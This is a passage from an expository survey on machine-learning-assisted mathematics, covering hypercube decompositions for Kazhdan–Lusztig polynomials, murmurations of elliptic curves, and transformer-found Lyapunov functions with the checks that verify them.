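### What the network picked out

Davies and colleagues took their main dataset from S₉. Intervals with large coefficients are rare, so a uniform sample would have contained few of them. They first used known equivalences to remove redundant intervals, which left about 2.9 million, and then kept one interval for each distinct polynomial among graphs with the same number of nodes. They used 80% of the resulting 24,322 graphs for training and 20% for testing. Because this collection was deliberately varied, test scores are a weaker guide to performance on a typical interval.

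Davies and colleagues used a message-passing network, which works directly on graphs. Each node started with only two numbers, the number of arrows going in and the number going out. In each round, every node updated its numbers using those of its neighbours. After four rounds, the network predicted each coefficient of the polynomial as a separate classification problem. Its input did not include the names of the permutations. They describe its accuracy across the coefficients as reasonable, and took this as some evidence for the conjecture, since four rounds of messages can express only fairly simple rules.

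They then presented the interval through a particular subgraph, adapted from work by Braden and MacPherson in 2001, and the predictions improved significantly. This suggested that the subgraph might be enough to calculate the polynomial.

The most useful clue came from gradient saliency. For each interval, they marked the nodes whose saliency was in the top 1% for the dataset, collected the edges among those nodes, and looked up which two numbers each edge swaps. In S₉, 15 of the 36 possible swaps are extremal, meaning that they involve 0 or 8, the smallest and largest numbers. Swaps of neighbouring numbers, such as 3 and 4, are called simple. When the network predicted the coefficients of q³ and q⁴, extremal swaps were overrepresented among the salient edges, mostly in place of simple ones. This was surprising because the standard calculation uses simple swaps. The pattern held over ten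 retrainings (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ for the extremal swaps), and for cutoffs anywhere from the top 5% to the top 0.5%.

Nobody can recover the swaps from an unlabelled interval, so the network cannot have used them directly. It must have responded to a feature of the graph's structure that tends to occur with them.

### Defining the decomposition

The mathematicians then asked what is special about swaps that involve 0. Let L be the set of permutations in [x, y] that have 0 in the same position as x does. An edge from a permutation in L leads outside L exactly when it swaps 0 with another number. Inside L, the 0 never moves, so deleting it turns L into an interval of permutations of n − 1 numbers. The edges that enter L from outside fit together into cubes.

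Blundell and colleagues turned this into a definition that doesn't mention the names. A hypercube is the graph whose nodes are the subsets of a finite set, with an arrow from each subset to every subset that has one member fewer. A set with one member gives a single arrow, two members give a diamond, and three give an ordinary cube. A group of arrows into a node spans a hypercube if the graph contains exactly one hypercube with those arrows at its base. The group spans a hypercube cluster if each selection of its arrows spans a hypercube whenever their starting nodes are incomparable, meaning that none of them is above another.

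A hypercube decomposition of [x, y] is then a set J of nodes that meets three conditions.

1. J consists of everything in the interval at or below some node z, where z is not y.
2. If J contains two edges of a diamond that share a node, it contains the whole diamond.
3. For every node v in J, the arrows into v from outside J span a hypercube cluster.

Anyone can check these conditions on a graph without knowing that it came from permutations. The set L always meets them, but other sets may meet them too.

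The formula is easier to state for a slightly different polynomial, ∂P, which contains the same information as P. If d is the difference in length between y and x,

∂P(x, y) = [P(q) − q^d · P(1/q)] / (1 − q).

To recover P, multiply ∂P by 1 − q and keep the terms of degree up to (d − 1)/2, which is the highest degree that P can have. The formula itself is

∂P(x, y) = inductive piece + hypercube piece.

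For the hypercube piece, let E be the set of arrows into x from nodes of the interval outside J. Each nonempty subset F of E spans a hypercube, whose top node is θ(F). If some of the arrows in F start at comparable nodes, only the highest ones count. Sum (q − 1)^(|F|−1) · P(θ(F), y) over all such F, where |F| is the number of arrows in F. Then replace q with 1/q and multiply by q^(d−1).

The inductive piece uses only nodes in J. The polynomials P(w, y), for all w in J except x, form a list, and for each v in J except x, the polynomials P(w, v) for the same nodes w form another. The first list can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of the others, with polynomials γ(v) as the weights. The inductive piece is the sum of γ(v) · ∂P(x, v) over these v.

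Every polynomial on the right-hand side belongs to a smaller interval inside [x, y], so the calculation never has to leave the interval.

### The interval from 0213 to 2301

The interval from 0213 to 2301 has ten nodes. For J we can take L, the permutations with 0 in first place.

| Length | In J | Outside J |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | | 2301 |
| 3 | 0321 | 1302, 2031, 2103 |
| 2 | 0231, 0312 | 1203, 2013 |
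| 1 | 0213 | |

Deleting the 0 from the four permutations in J leaves 213, 231, 312 and 321, which form an interval in the permutations of 1, 2 and 3. The polynomial P(v, 2301) is 1 for every v in the table other than 0213, and we want to find P(0213, 2301).

For the hypercube piece, two arrows enter 0213 from outside J, one from 1203 and one from 2013. Neither is above the other, and together they span a diamond with 2103 at the top. Each arrow contributes 1, and the pair contributes (q − 1) · 1, so the sum is 1 + 1 + q − 1 = 1 + q. The difference in length is 3, so we replace q with 1/q and multiply by q². The hypercube piece is q²(1 + 1/q) = q + q².

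The list of P(w, 2301) for w = 0231, 0312 and 0321 is (1, 1, 1). The list for v = 0321 is also (1, 1, 1), because 0231 and 0312 are both below 0321 and the polynomials are all 1. So 0321 has weight 1, the others have weight 0, and the inductive piece is ∂P(0213, 0321). The interval from 0213 to 0321 is a diamond with P = 1 and d = 2, so the inductive piece equals (1 − q²)/(1 − q) = 1 + q.

Adding the pieces gives (1 + q) + (q + q²) = 1 + 2q + q². Multiplying by 1 − q gives 1 + q − q² − q³. Since P has degree at most 1, we keep only the terms up to that degree and get P = 1 + q, which is correct.

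The 4-crown has three other hypercube decompositions, one below each of the other nodes of length 3. The set below 2103 consists of the permutations with 3 in last place, so it is the mirror image of L. The set below 1302 contains 0213, 0312, 1203 and 1302. No number stays in the same place in all four, but the set still meets all three conditions. Someone with only the unlabelled graph could not tell which of the four decompositions was L, but could use any of them here, because the crown is symmetrical and the same arithmetic gives the same answer.

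Blundell and colleagues also work through a larger case, from 10243 to 41230, where some of the intermediate polynomials are not 1. The inductive piece is the sum of ∂P(10243, 14230) = 1 + 2q + 2q² + q³, with weight 1, and ∂P(10243, 10432) = 1 + q, with weight q, which equals 1 + 3q + 3q² + q³. Adding the hypercube piece, q² + 2q³ + q⁴, gives 1 + 3q + 4q² + 3q³ + q⁴, and P is 1 + 2q + q².

### Theorem and conjecture

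The 2021 theorem is that the formula is correct for L, for every interval in every symmetric group. Finding L requires knowing where each permutation has its 0, whereas the combinatorial invariance conjecture is that the polynomials can be determined without that information. So the theorem provides a new way to calculate the polynomials but does not prove that the unlabelled graph determines them.

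The proof of the theorem is geometric. For each interval there is a projective variety (a shape defined by polynomial equations) whose intersection cohomology groups have the coefficients of ∂P as their dimensions. These groups count holes in a way that still works for shapes with singular points. The set L splits the variety into a closed part and the rest, and the rest shrinks onto the variety of the smaller interval L. Ordinarily the dimensions for two parts need not add up to those of the whole, because a hole in one part can cancel a hole in the other. Here each group has a number called its weight, and the weights match in a way that rules out cancellation, so the dimensions add up. The closed part gives the hypercube piece, and the rest gives the inductive piece. For the interval from 0213 to 2301, the variety is a product of two spheres, with dimensions 1, 2 and 1, and each part contributes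 the dimensions of one sphere.

The conjecture is that the formula is correct for every hypercube decomposition. If true, it implies combinatorial invariance for symmetric groups. Given an unlabelled interval, one could search its sets of nodes for one that meets the three conditions, then apply the formula, using the polynomials already found in the same way for smaller intervals. The search must succeed because L meets the conditions. The conjecture is equivalent to saying that the sum of the two pieces is the same for every decomposition. Blundell and colleagues show that it would be enough to prove that a certain cohomology group always has matching weights, as it does for L.

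The evidence in 2021 was computational, and the two papers report it differently. Davies and colleagues report checking all of the roughly 3 million intervals in the groups up to S₇, and more than 130,000 non-isomorphic intervals sampled from S₈ and S₉. Blundell and colleagues also report checking all intervals up to S₇, but more than a million non-isomorphic ones from S₈ and S₉. In their introduction, they describe the check as covering all intervals up to S₉, which cannot be true if S₉ alone has many billions of intervals, as Davies and colleagues estimate. It is safest to assume a complete check up to S₇ and a sample of at least 130,000 non-isomorphic intervals from S₈ and S₉.

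This evidence is better than the datasets behind the false conjecture about knots, because that conjecture left two constants open, while this formula must give an exact polynomial. One wrong coefficient for any decomposition would refute it. The formula had many chances to fail, since a large interval can have many decompositions.

The formula is limited to symmetric groups. Lusztig and Dyer's conjecture covers all Coxeter groups, including H₃, the symmetry group of the icosahedron. One interval in H₃ is a 5-crown, with rings of five instead of the 4-crown's rings of four, and Blundell and colleagues found that it has no hypercube decomposition.

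As with the knots, the theorem does not show that the network used the formula. The saliency result is a tendency across thousands of graphs, and the input that improved the predictions was the subgraph from earlier work, not the hypercube. A direct test would alter the edges that enter L in some graphs and check whether the predictions change more than when other edges are altered. The network contributed by drawing attention to swaps involving 0, which Blundell and colleagues name as their original reason for considering L.

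### Partial results since 2021

Barkley and Gaetz (2024) proved the 2021 conjecture for lower intervals, the first non-trivial class for which it was established. Combinatorial invariance was already known for these intervals, but the new result is stronger because it applies to each of their hypercube decompositions. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) reports that combinatorial invariance now also holds for elementary intervals in symmetric groups, a wider class that includes the lower ones. That work led to a new conjecture about hypercube decompositions, which would also imply combinatorial invariance for symmetric groups. The 2026 paper deals with standard decompositions, which, like L, come from the labels. The difficulty is again to get from these to all decompositions.

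According to *Double shortcuts*, combinatorial invariance holds for all intervals in symmetric groups in which the lengths of x and y differ by at most 10. This covers every interval in S₅, where no permutation has more than 10 inversions, but in S₉ the difference can be as much as 36. For Weyl groups, a larger family that includes the symmetric groups, the limit is 8.

Barkley, Gaetz and Lam (2026), in *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, instead treat only the coefficient of q. The constant term is always 1 when x is below y, so when the lengths of x and y differ by 3 or 4, only the coefficient of q remains to be found. The network had favoured extremal swaps in the coefficients of q³ and q⁴, which appear only when the lengths differ by at least 7.

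Two other lines of work do not use hypercubes. One uses special matchings, which pair each node of an interval with a node one level above or below it. If a is one level below b and the two are not partners, then a's partner must be below b's partner. A special matching reduces the calculation to smaller intervals. *Special Matchings, Brenti's Conjecture, and the Combinatorial Invariance Conjecture* (2026) characterised the special matchings of every interval in the symmetric groups and proved Francesco Brenti's conjecture that this reduction always gives the right answer.

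However, some intervals, such as the 4-crown, have no special matching. If the bottom node's partner were a node a, one level up, the other three nodes on a's level would all need partners directly above a, and the crown has only two nodes there. In *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group*, Caselli and Marietti (2026) get around this by making the interval bigger. The interval from 0123 to 2301 adds four permutations to the crown, and it has a special matching that swaps the two middle numbers of each permutation. This matching pairs six of the crown's ten nodes with each other (2301 with 2031, 0321 with 0231, and 2103 with 2013) and the other four with the added permutations. Caselli and Marietti prove that a partial matching of this kind, if it can't be extended further within the original interval, determines the smallest larger interval that completes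 it. They use this to calculate the polynomials from the unlabelled graph for a family that includes every interval whose bottom permutation has length 0 or 1.

The other approach counts routes. In the 4-crown, there are eight upward routes of three steps from 0213 to 2301. A flip replaces one of a route's two intermediate permutations with the only available alternative. Flips connect all eight routes in a ring, so the routes belong to a single flipclass. If the possible swaps are put in a suitable order, such as 01, 02, 03, 12, 13, 23, only one of the eight routes uses its swaps in increasing order. It swaps 0 with 1, then 1 with 2, then 1 with 3. By a theorem of Dyer's, counts of increasing routes determine the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. It would therefore be enough to prove that the number of increasing routes in a flipclass depends only on the flipclass's shape.

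In *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) proved a first case, that for Weyl groups a flipclass has exactly one increasing route if and only if none of the rings made by alternating two kinds of flip has more than eight members. The 4-crown's ring has exactly eight. The general statement is stronger than combinatorial invariance for Weyl groups, and its analogue for the icosahedral family that includes H₃ is false. Esposito and colleagues disclose that two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, suggested one of the paper's theorems and its proof. Caselli and Marietti say they developed their results without any AI.

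### The OpenAI manuscript

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, including a claimed proof of the combinatorial invariance conjecture. *PatternMiner* (2026), a paper on using language models to train and interpret small networks, cites this manuscript as *Combinatorial invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials*, dated 24 September 2026.

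The status of this proof was still unsettled in November 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the release's 372 families of papers, notes that most of the manuscripts had no Lean version and that none had yet been peer reviewed. Xie did not examine the family that includes this manuscript. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI has acknowledged that proofs without a formal check may contain errors.

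Specialists have avoided saying whether the claimed proof is correct. Caselli and Marietti already had a preliminary version of their paper when the release came out, and they added a remark that their approach is of interest "regardless of the eventual status of the claimed proof". Esposito and colleagues, writing in November, also say that the manuscript "claims to prove" the conjecture. In introducing their own results, neither group mentions a Lean version, a confirmation by other mathematicians, or the method of the proof. A Lean version would settle whether the argument is valid, although someone would still have to check that it defined the Bruhat graph and the polynomials correctly.

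It is therefore unclear whether the proof uses hypercube decompositions. If the proof covers all Coxeter groups, it cannot rely on them alone, because the 5-crown in H₃ has none.

Even a correct proof of combinatorial invariance might leave the 2021 conjecture open. Such a proof would show that the unlabelled graph determines the polynomial, and the 2021 theorem shows that L produces that polynomial. Neither result implies that a decomposition unrelated to L, such as the set below 1302 in the 4-crown, gives the right polynomial in every interval. The conjecture about flipclasses might also remain open, and Esposito and colleagues list it as unsettled whether or not the manuscript's proof is correct.

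## Murmurations of elliptic curves

The knot and permutation projects trained networks to look for a relation. In number theory, He, Lee and colleagues found one in *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2022) while trying to explain why a much simpler program worked so well. Within two years, mathematicians had proved a theorem about the pattern, but for a different family of objects. Several partial results now exist for elliptic curves, but nobody has proved the pattern in its original form.

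### Counting points modulo a prime

An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, where A and B are whole numbers and the curve has no cusp and does not cross itself. Number theorists look for its rational points, the solutions in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. Rational points can be very hard to find, so number theorists also count solutions modulo a prime p, where the two sides of the equation only have to leave the same remainder when divided by p.

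Modulo 5, the right-hand side of y² = x³ − x is 0 when x is 0, 1 or 4, it is 1 when x is 2, and it is 4 when x is 3. The number 0 has one square root, while 1 and 4 have two each, so the equation has 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 solutions. Mathematicians also count one point at infinity, which makes 8.

About half of all remainders have square roots, so a curve should have roughly p + 1 points. The coefficient a_p is the shortfall:

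a_p = p + 1 − (number of points).

In the example, a_5 = 6 − 8 = −2. A negative coefficient means that the curve has more points than expected. Hasse proved that a_p always lies between −2√p and 2√p.

The rank of a curve is the number of independent rational points needed to generate infinitely many others, so a curve with finitely many rational points has rank 0. The conductor is a whole number that measures the curve's complexity. Its prime factors are the primes modulo which the curve has a cusp or a crossing.

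No algorithm is known to compute the rank of every curve, but number theorists have long believed that curves of higher rank tend to have more points modulo primes. In their retrospective *Murmurations*, He, Lee and colleagues (2026) add up the coefficients of each of two curves for the 25 primes below 100. The total is 31 for y² + y = x³ + x² + x, which has rank 0, and −14 for y² + y = x³ − x, which has rank 1.

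### From a classifier to an average

Three of the four discoverers had already trained a logistic regression to tell curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1 using each curve's first 500 coefficients. This method multiplies each coefficient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. It was right more than 97% of the time.

Several experts suggested that the classifier might have been detecting each curve's root number, which is +1 or −1 and appears in a symmetry of the curve's L-function, a function built from all its coefficients. The root number is +1 for curves of rank 0 and −1 for curves of rank 1. But it was not clear how anyone could compute the root number from finitely many coefficients, and it does not separate rank 0 from rank 2.

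The 2022 experiments tested this with 20,000 curves of each rank, conductors up to 100,000 and the coefficients for the first 1,000 primes.

| Ranks to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 96.1% |
| 0 and 2 | 99.6% |
| 1 and 2 | 99.9% |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 97.5% |

The classifier was better at separating ranks 0 and 2, which have the same root number, than ranks 0 and 1, so it could not have been relying on the root number alone.

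To see what separated the ranks, He and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the inputs that varies most across the data. For conductors between 10,000 and 40,000, the largest weights were on the first hundred or so primes. When they narrowed the range to between 7,500 and 10,000 and left out rank 2, the weights formed a smooth wave, which led them to look for a wave in the coefficients themselves.

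They took all the curves in the narrower range, counting those with identical coefficients once, which gave 4,328 of rank 0 and 5,194 of rank 1. For each prime p up to 7,919, they averaged a_p over each group. The rank-0 average was positive for small primes, turned negative near p = 1,151 and became positive again near p = 2,731. The rank-1 average was roughly its mirror image. Between those two primes, curves of rank 1 had fewer points on average than curves of rank 0, the opposite of what the usual belief suggests. The plots looked like flocks of starlings, hence the name "murmurations".

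The effect is far too small to see in a single curve. For conductors between 8,000 and 9,000, the formula fitted to the rank-0 averages gives about 1.3 at p = 397, where the coefficient of one curve can be anything from −39 to 39. The wavelength grows with the conductor, so averaging over a wide range, such as all conductors up to 100,000, makes the wave much less apparent.

Murmurations probably do not account for much of the classifier's success. Its training data covered that wide range, and ten coefficients were enough to separate rank 2 from the lower ranks with about 97% accuracy. The 2026 retrospective reports that saliency curves and convolutional filters also detect murmurations, but that the older bias towards more points dominates their signals. According to the retrospective, the important steps were choosing how to represent the curves and how to average them, not training a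 complicated model.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT then found two regularities that made a precise statement possible. The pattern depends on the prime p and the conductor N mainly through the ratio p/N, and curves of even and odd rank produce mirror-image waves. Later researchers therefore multiplied each a_p by the curve's root number before averaging, which combines the two waves into one.

### Zubrilina's theorem

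The first proof was about modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions of a complex variable. The basic ones, called newforms, have a coefficient for each prime, a root number, a level and a weight. By the modularity theorem, every elliptic curve has a matching newform of weight 2, with the same coefficients and a level equal to the curve's conductor.

Most newforms of weight 2 do not come from elliptic curves. A prime level near 9,000 has about 750 of them, while the data from 2022 average fewer than four classes of curves of rank 0 or 1 per conductor. The whole family is easier to work with, because the sum of root number times coefficient over all newforms of one level is the trace of a matrix. A trace formula that Skoruppa and Zagier corrected expresses this sum in terms of class numbers, which count the essentially different expressions ax² + bxy + cy² with a given value of b²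 − 4ac.

Zubrilina (2023), in *Murmurations*, averaged over all newforms whose level is square-free (not divisible by any square above 1) and lies in a short range starting at X. She proved that as X grows, the average for a prime P approaches a function of y = P/X alone. For weight 2, where the average is simply that of root number times a_P, the function is

M(y) ≈ 7.86√y − 17.03y + 3.97·Σ ν(r)√(4y − r²),

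where the sum runs over whole numbers r from 1 to 2√y. The factor ν(r) depends on the primes that divide r, with ν(1) = 1 and ν(2) = 11/7.

Each term comes from a part of the trace formula. A class number is roughly √|b² − 4ac| times a factor that varies irregularly, and averaging over many levels replaces that factor with a constant. The trace formula contains class numbers for 4PN − r²N², whose square root is N√(4P/N − r²), and these produce the sum over r. A class number for 4PN produces the √y term, and a separate −(P + 1) produces the −y term. The number of newforms at a level is roughly proportional to N, so after dividing by it, the result depends only on P/N. This is the scale invariance Sutherland had seen in the data.

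| P/X | M(P/X) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 |
| 1 | −2.30 |
| 1.25 | 1.66 |

A positive value means that newforms with root number +1 tend to have larger coefficients than those with root number −1. The curve has a kink wherever a new r enters the sum, at P/X = 1/4, 1, 9/4 and so on. Zubrilina also showed that the curve changes sign infinitely often. For weights above 2, each term in the sum is also multiplied by a Chebyshev polynomial.

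Zubrilina's theorem still holds, but parts of her written proof needed repair. *On murmurations* (Nelson, Ross and colleagues, 2026) points out that her version of the trace formula had the Chebyshev factor outside the sum over r, although the factor depends on r, and that her proof then estimated the sum without it. At weight 2, the case closest to elliptic curves, the factor is always 1, so the mistake has no effect. The paper gives a new proof for all weights and credits Zubrilina with the strategy and the main framework.

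They also found a gap in a second result of hers, about averages over a wide range of levels, from X to a fixed multiple of X. She had assumed the Riemann hypothesis there, and they proved the result without it.

Other mathematicians have proved murmurations in further families. *Murmurations of modular forms in the weight aspect* (Bober, Booker and colleagues, 2023) does so for level 1 as the weight grows, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. But Zubrilina writes that her results do not explain the murmurations of elliptic curves, and that a different curve from the one she found for modular forms best fits the elliptic-curve data. The behaviour of four newforms would hardly affect an average over 750, so a theorem about the large family cannot determine what happens in the small one.

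### Elliptic curves ordered by height

Mathematicians can prove very little about averages over elliptic curves of similar conductor. Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, call the prospects for even a partial result grim. They instead ordered curves by height, the larger of 4|A|³ and 27B², because mathematicians know much more about the statistics of curves in this order.

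The pattern disappears when the curves are ordered by height instead of conductor. Curves of similar height can have very different conductors, so at any one prime they are at different points of the wave. Jonathan Bober suggested first averaging each curve over its own range of primes, set by a fixed range of p/N, where p is the prime and N is the conductor. If that range is 0.10 to 0.11, a curve of conductor 1,000 contributes the primes between 100 and 110, and a curve of conductor 100,000 contributes those between 10,000 and 11,000. The wave reappears when these results are averaged over all curves up to a given height.

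The calculation also gives some idea of why root numbers and coefficients are correlated at all. L-functions have coefficients a_n for every whole number n, not only for primes. The symmetry that contains the root number allows Sawin and Sutherland to rewrite a sum of root number times a_n, for n near a fixed multiple of the conductor, as a sum of plain coefficients multiplied by oscillating functions. The root number cancels out. They then average over curves, and for a fixed n the average of a_n tends to 0 unless n is a perfect square. The first term that remains is n = 1, and a_1 is 1 for every curve. At p/N = u, it contributes

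2π√u · J₁(4π√u),

where J₁ is a Bessel function, which looks like a slowly fading sine wave. The wave is therefore a regular oscillation in √u. This agrees with the fits from 2022, in which the exponent of p inside the sine was close to 0.5 for every range of conductors.

Sawin and Sutherland used this method to state a conjecture for primes, with the same first term and many corrections. They proved a slightly different statement, which averages over numbers with no prime factor up to a limit and raises the limit only after the height has gone to infinity. With a limit of 7, for example, the average includes 121 and 143 as well as the primes above 7. At any fixed limit, composite numbers eventually make up nearly all of the average. To extend the result to primes, they rely on a heuristic that treats the primes as a random sample of the remaining numbers, and they think a proof for primes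 would be very difficult. The theorem also uses a smooth weighting instead of a sharp cutoff at the ends of the range, which they regard as a smaller obstacle.

They tested the conjecture on curves of height up to 2²⁸, in 2,000 narrow ranges of p/N. The agreement was good and improved with height, though the measured averages were slightly too low. Curves of rank 2 could cause this, since they have low coefficients and are believed to have root number +1. But their share rises over the heights tested while the error shrinks, so this explanation is incomplete.

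*Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (Cowan, 2024) gives a result for curves ordered by height that uses only primes and their powers, which brings it closer to a result about primes alone. It depends on unproved conjectures about averages of ratios of L-functions, among other assumptions. Sawin and Sutherland note that nobody knows how to compute the values of Cowan's formula, so it can't yet be compared with data.

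The newest result is in Kumar's *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026), which starts from a simpler theorem of Sawin and Sutherland that includes every n, not only those without small prime factors. Kumar proves that the theorem's formula still holds if the range of n/N narrows by a factor of up to nearly H^0.3 as the height limit H grows. He writes that there is still no proof of a murmuration density, the counterpart of Zubrilina's M(y), for elliptic curves.

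As with the knot theorem, the statement had to change before anyone could prove it. The first knot conjecture was false, but there is no sign that the original murmurations are an accident of the data. Mathematicians changed the objects, the ordering and the average because they had no tools for the original ones. Their theorems prove that similar waves persist in neighbouring families, which makes it easier to believe that the wave in the 2022 plots persists for larger conductors, but they do not prove that it does or give its shape. Cowan wrote that there was no theorem, conjecture or even heuristic prediction for the 2022 experiment, and Sawin and Sutherland's conjecture is for a different average.

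## Lyapunov functions guessed by a transformer

With knots, permutations and elliptic curves, people had to turn a pattern into a statement before anyone could prove it. In the study of stability, a network can instead write its answer as a formula that a reader can prove correct in a few lines, though the proof covers only that answer.

### Stability and Lyapunov's test

A dynamical system is a rule for how some quantities change over time, such as the position and speed of a weight on a spring. An equilibrium is a state in which nothing changes. It is stable if the system stays as close to it as we like, as long as the system starts close enough. It is globally asymptotically stable if the system also approaches it over time from every starting state.

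Nobody can follow infinitely many trajectories one by one. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov found a method that avoids this by generalising the idea of energy. With friction, the energy of the weight on the spring is zero at rest, positive in every other state, and never rises. The weight cannot move far away, because it would need more energy than it started with.

A Lyapunov function is any quantity V that serves the same purpose. With x′ as the rate at which x changes and the equilibrium at the origin, V must meet three conditions.

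1. V is 0 at the origin and positive everywhere else.
2. V grows without bound as the state moves far away.
3. V′, the rate of change of V along a trajectory, is never positive.

We can calculate V′ directly from the equations without solving them. If V′ is strictly negative everywhere except the origin, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable.

No one knows a general method for finding V. Mathematicians have proved that large classes of stable systems must have a Lyapunov function, but *Lyapunov stability and uniqueness problems for Hamilton-Jacobi equations without monotonicity* (2025) notes that such theorems usually give no clue to finding one. The standard software for polynomial systems, SOSTOOLS, searches for a polynomial V of a chosen degree such that V and −V′ are both sums of squares, and so cannot be negative. This works only for fairly small systems.

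### One check by hand

Consider the system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo introduced it in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011). As the title implies, SOSTOOLS must fail on it. Take

V = ln(1 + x²) + y².

Both terms are 0 at the origin, at least one is positive anywhere else, and V grows without bound as x or y does. For the third condition, the chain rule gives

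V′ = [2x/(1 + x²)]·(−x + xy) + 2y·(−y).

Let s = x²/(1 + x²), which is at least 0 and always less than 1. The first term is then 2s(y − 1), so

V′ = −2(y² − sy + s) = −2[(y − s/2)² + s(1 − s/4)].

Neither part of the bracket can be negative. The second part is 0 only when x = 0, and then the first part is y². So V′ is negative everywhere except the origin, which is therefore globally asymptotically stable.

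The check doesn't depend on how V was found. V is a certificate, an object that lets anyone check one particular answer by a fixed procedure. The factors of a large number are another example, because they can be very hard to find but are easy to check by multiplying them.

No polynomial works because trajectories can travel very far out before they come back. In the explicit solution given in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018), a trajectory that starts at (10, 10) reaches about (8,103, 1) after 2.3 units of time. In general, a trajectory from (k, k) reaches (e^(k−1), 1). A polynomial V grows like a power of k at the first point but exponentially at the second, so for large k it would have to rise along the way. The logarithm in the function above offsets this exponential growth, and for k = 10 the function falls from 104.6 to 19.0. The 2018 paper proves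 that no ratio of polynomials works either.

### Problems made from their answers

In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to write a Lyapunov function for a given system. Training required many systems with known Lyapunov functions. Most random systems are unstable, and there is usually no way to calculate a Lyapunov function for a stable one, so they chose the function first and then built a system to match.

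Suppose the answer is V = x² + y². Its gradient, the direction in which V rises fastest, is (2x, 2y). A system that always moves against the gradient certainly has V as a Lyapunov function, but then recovering V is only an exercise in integration. Alfarano and colleagues therefore multiply each component of the reversed gradient by a random function that is never negative. They then add random motion at right angles to the gradient, which leaves V unchanged. If the multipliers are 1 and x², and the added motion is x times (2y, −2x), the result is

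x′ = −2x + 2xy,
y′ = −2x² − 2x²y.

Here V′ = −4x² − 4x²y², which is never positive, as the construction guarantees. The program also expands and simplifies the equations to hide traces of the construction.

They made a million polynomial systems and a million non-polynomial ones this way, with two to five equations each. The polynomial ones took 210 hours of processor time. The forward method, which generates random polynomial systems and keeps those that a sum-of-squares solver can handle, took 9,670 hours to produce 300,000 examples. These had only barrier functions, a weaker kind of certificate that may be 0 away from the origin. Still, adding just 300 of them to the million polynomial systems raised the transformer's accuracy on a separate set of solver-made systems from 73% to 83%.

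The transformer writes V as an explicit formula, one symbol at a time. It usually produces 50 candidates for each system, and Alfarano and colleagues count a success if any of them passes a check. The networks trained on polynomial answers necessarily failed on the system in the worked example. One trained on non-polynomial answers, with 100 candidates, produced ln(1 + 5x²) + y². The check above works for this function with s = 5x²/(1 + 5x²) and no other change, and any positive number could replace the 5. This was a rediscovery, since the original paper had used a similar function and ln(1 + x²) was one of the default functions for building training examples.

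### Success rates

Alfarano and colleagues compared the transformer with findlyap, their own Python counterpart of the SOSTOOLS routine, and with three tools that train a neural network to be V. Of these three tools, LyzNet did best on every set in the table.

| Test systems | Transformer | findlyap | LyzNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, made backwards | 99% | 15% | 24% |
| Polynomial, solvable by SOSTOOLS | 84% | not tested | 46% |
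| Random polynomial, 2–3 equations | 11.8% | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| Random polynomial, 2–5 equations | 10.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Random non-polynomial, 2–3 equations | 12.7% | not applicable | 3.5% |

The last three rows come closest to new mathematics, because nobody chose those systems for having a known answer. They are also hard to interpret, because Alfarano and colleagues removed the obviously unstable systems, but nobody knows how many of the rest are stable. The 12.7% could therefore be most of the possible successes or a small part of them. LyzNet and its rivals were also at a disadvantage, because they were designed to find functions that work near the equilibrium, not everywhere.

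The comparison with people is even weaker. Twenty-five first-year master's students each had 30 minutes for three systems from the set in the second row, and together they solved 7 of 75.

A later test casts doubt on the transformer's advantage over sum-of-squares methods. Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, gave every method 300 seconds per system and judged all the answers the same way. On 400 polynomial systems, SOSTOOLS itself succeeded on 174, findlyap on 92 and the 2024 transformer on 81. The transformer also solved 60 of 200 non-polynomial systems, which SOSTOOLS cannot attempt. The two tests are not directly comparable, because Fu and colleagues asked only for a function that works on a bounded region. The much higher success rates also suggest that their systems were easier. Still, the tenfold advantage on polynomial systems seems to depend heavily on the choice of systems and solver,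 while the results on non-polynomial systems hold up better.

### What the checkers can miss

An exact check proves an answer correct, but not all checking software is exact. For polynomial systems, Alfarano and colleagues used a solver that looks for sums of squares. It rounds numbers, so the squares it finds may add up only approximately to the right polynomial. It can also miss correct answers, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares.

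The 12.7% figure for non-polynomial systems comes from a program that searches numerically for a point where one of the conditions fails. Finding no such point is good evidence but not a proof. Alfarano and colleagues therefore also used dReal, an SMT solver, which is a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. If no values make V′ positive, the third condition holds. Even then, the guarantee covers only a chosen ball around the origin, whereas the definition of a global Lyapunov function covers the whole space.

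The success rate on non-polynomial systems fell to 8.3% when dReal checked the answers. Alfarano and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to timeouts, which they count as failures. In their test of answers for random systems, dReal had two hours for each answer. It confirmed 92%, ran out of time on 6%, and found that 2% were false even though they had passed the first check. On functions that were correct by construction, dReal never returned a wrong verdict, but it failed to finish 17% of them within ten minutes.

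The inequalities are hard to check near the origin, because V and V′ are both 0 at the origin and very close to 0 around it. In the worked example, V′ at x = y = 0.001 is about −0.000004. dReal allows for a small error, and if that error is 0.001, it cannot tell this value from a violation. It then returns "δ-sat", which neither confirms nor refutes the condition. Many tools avoid the problem by leaving out a small ball around the origin, but then the proof doesn't cover what trajectories do inside it.

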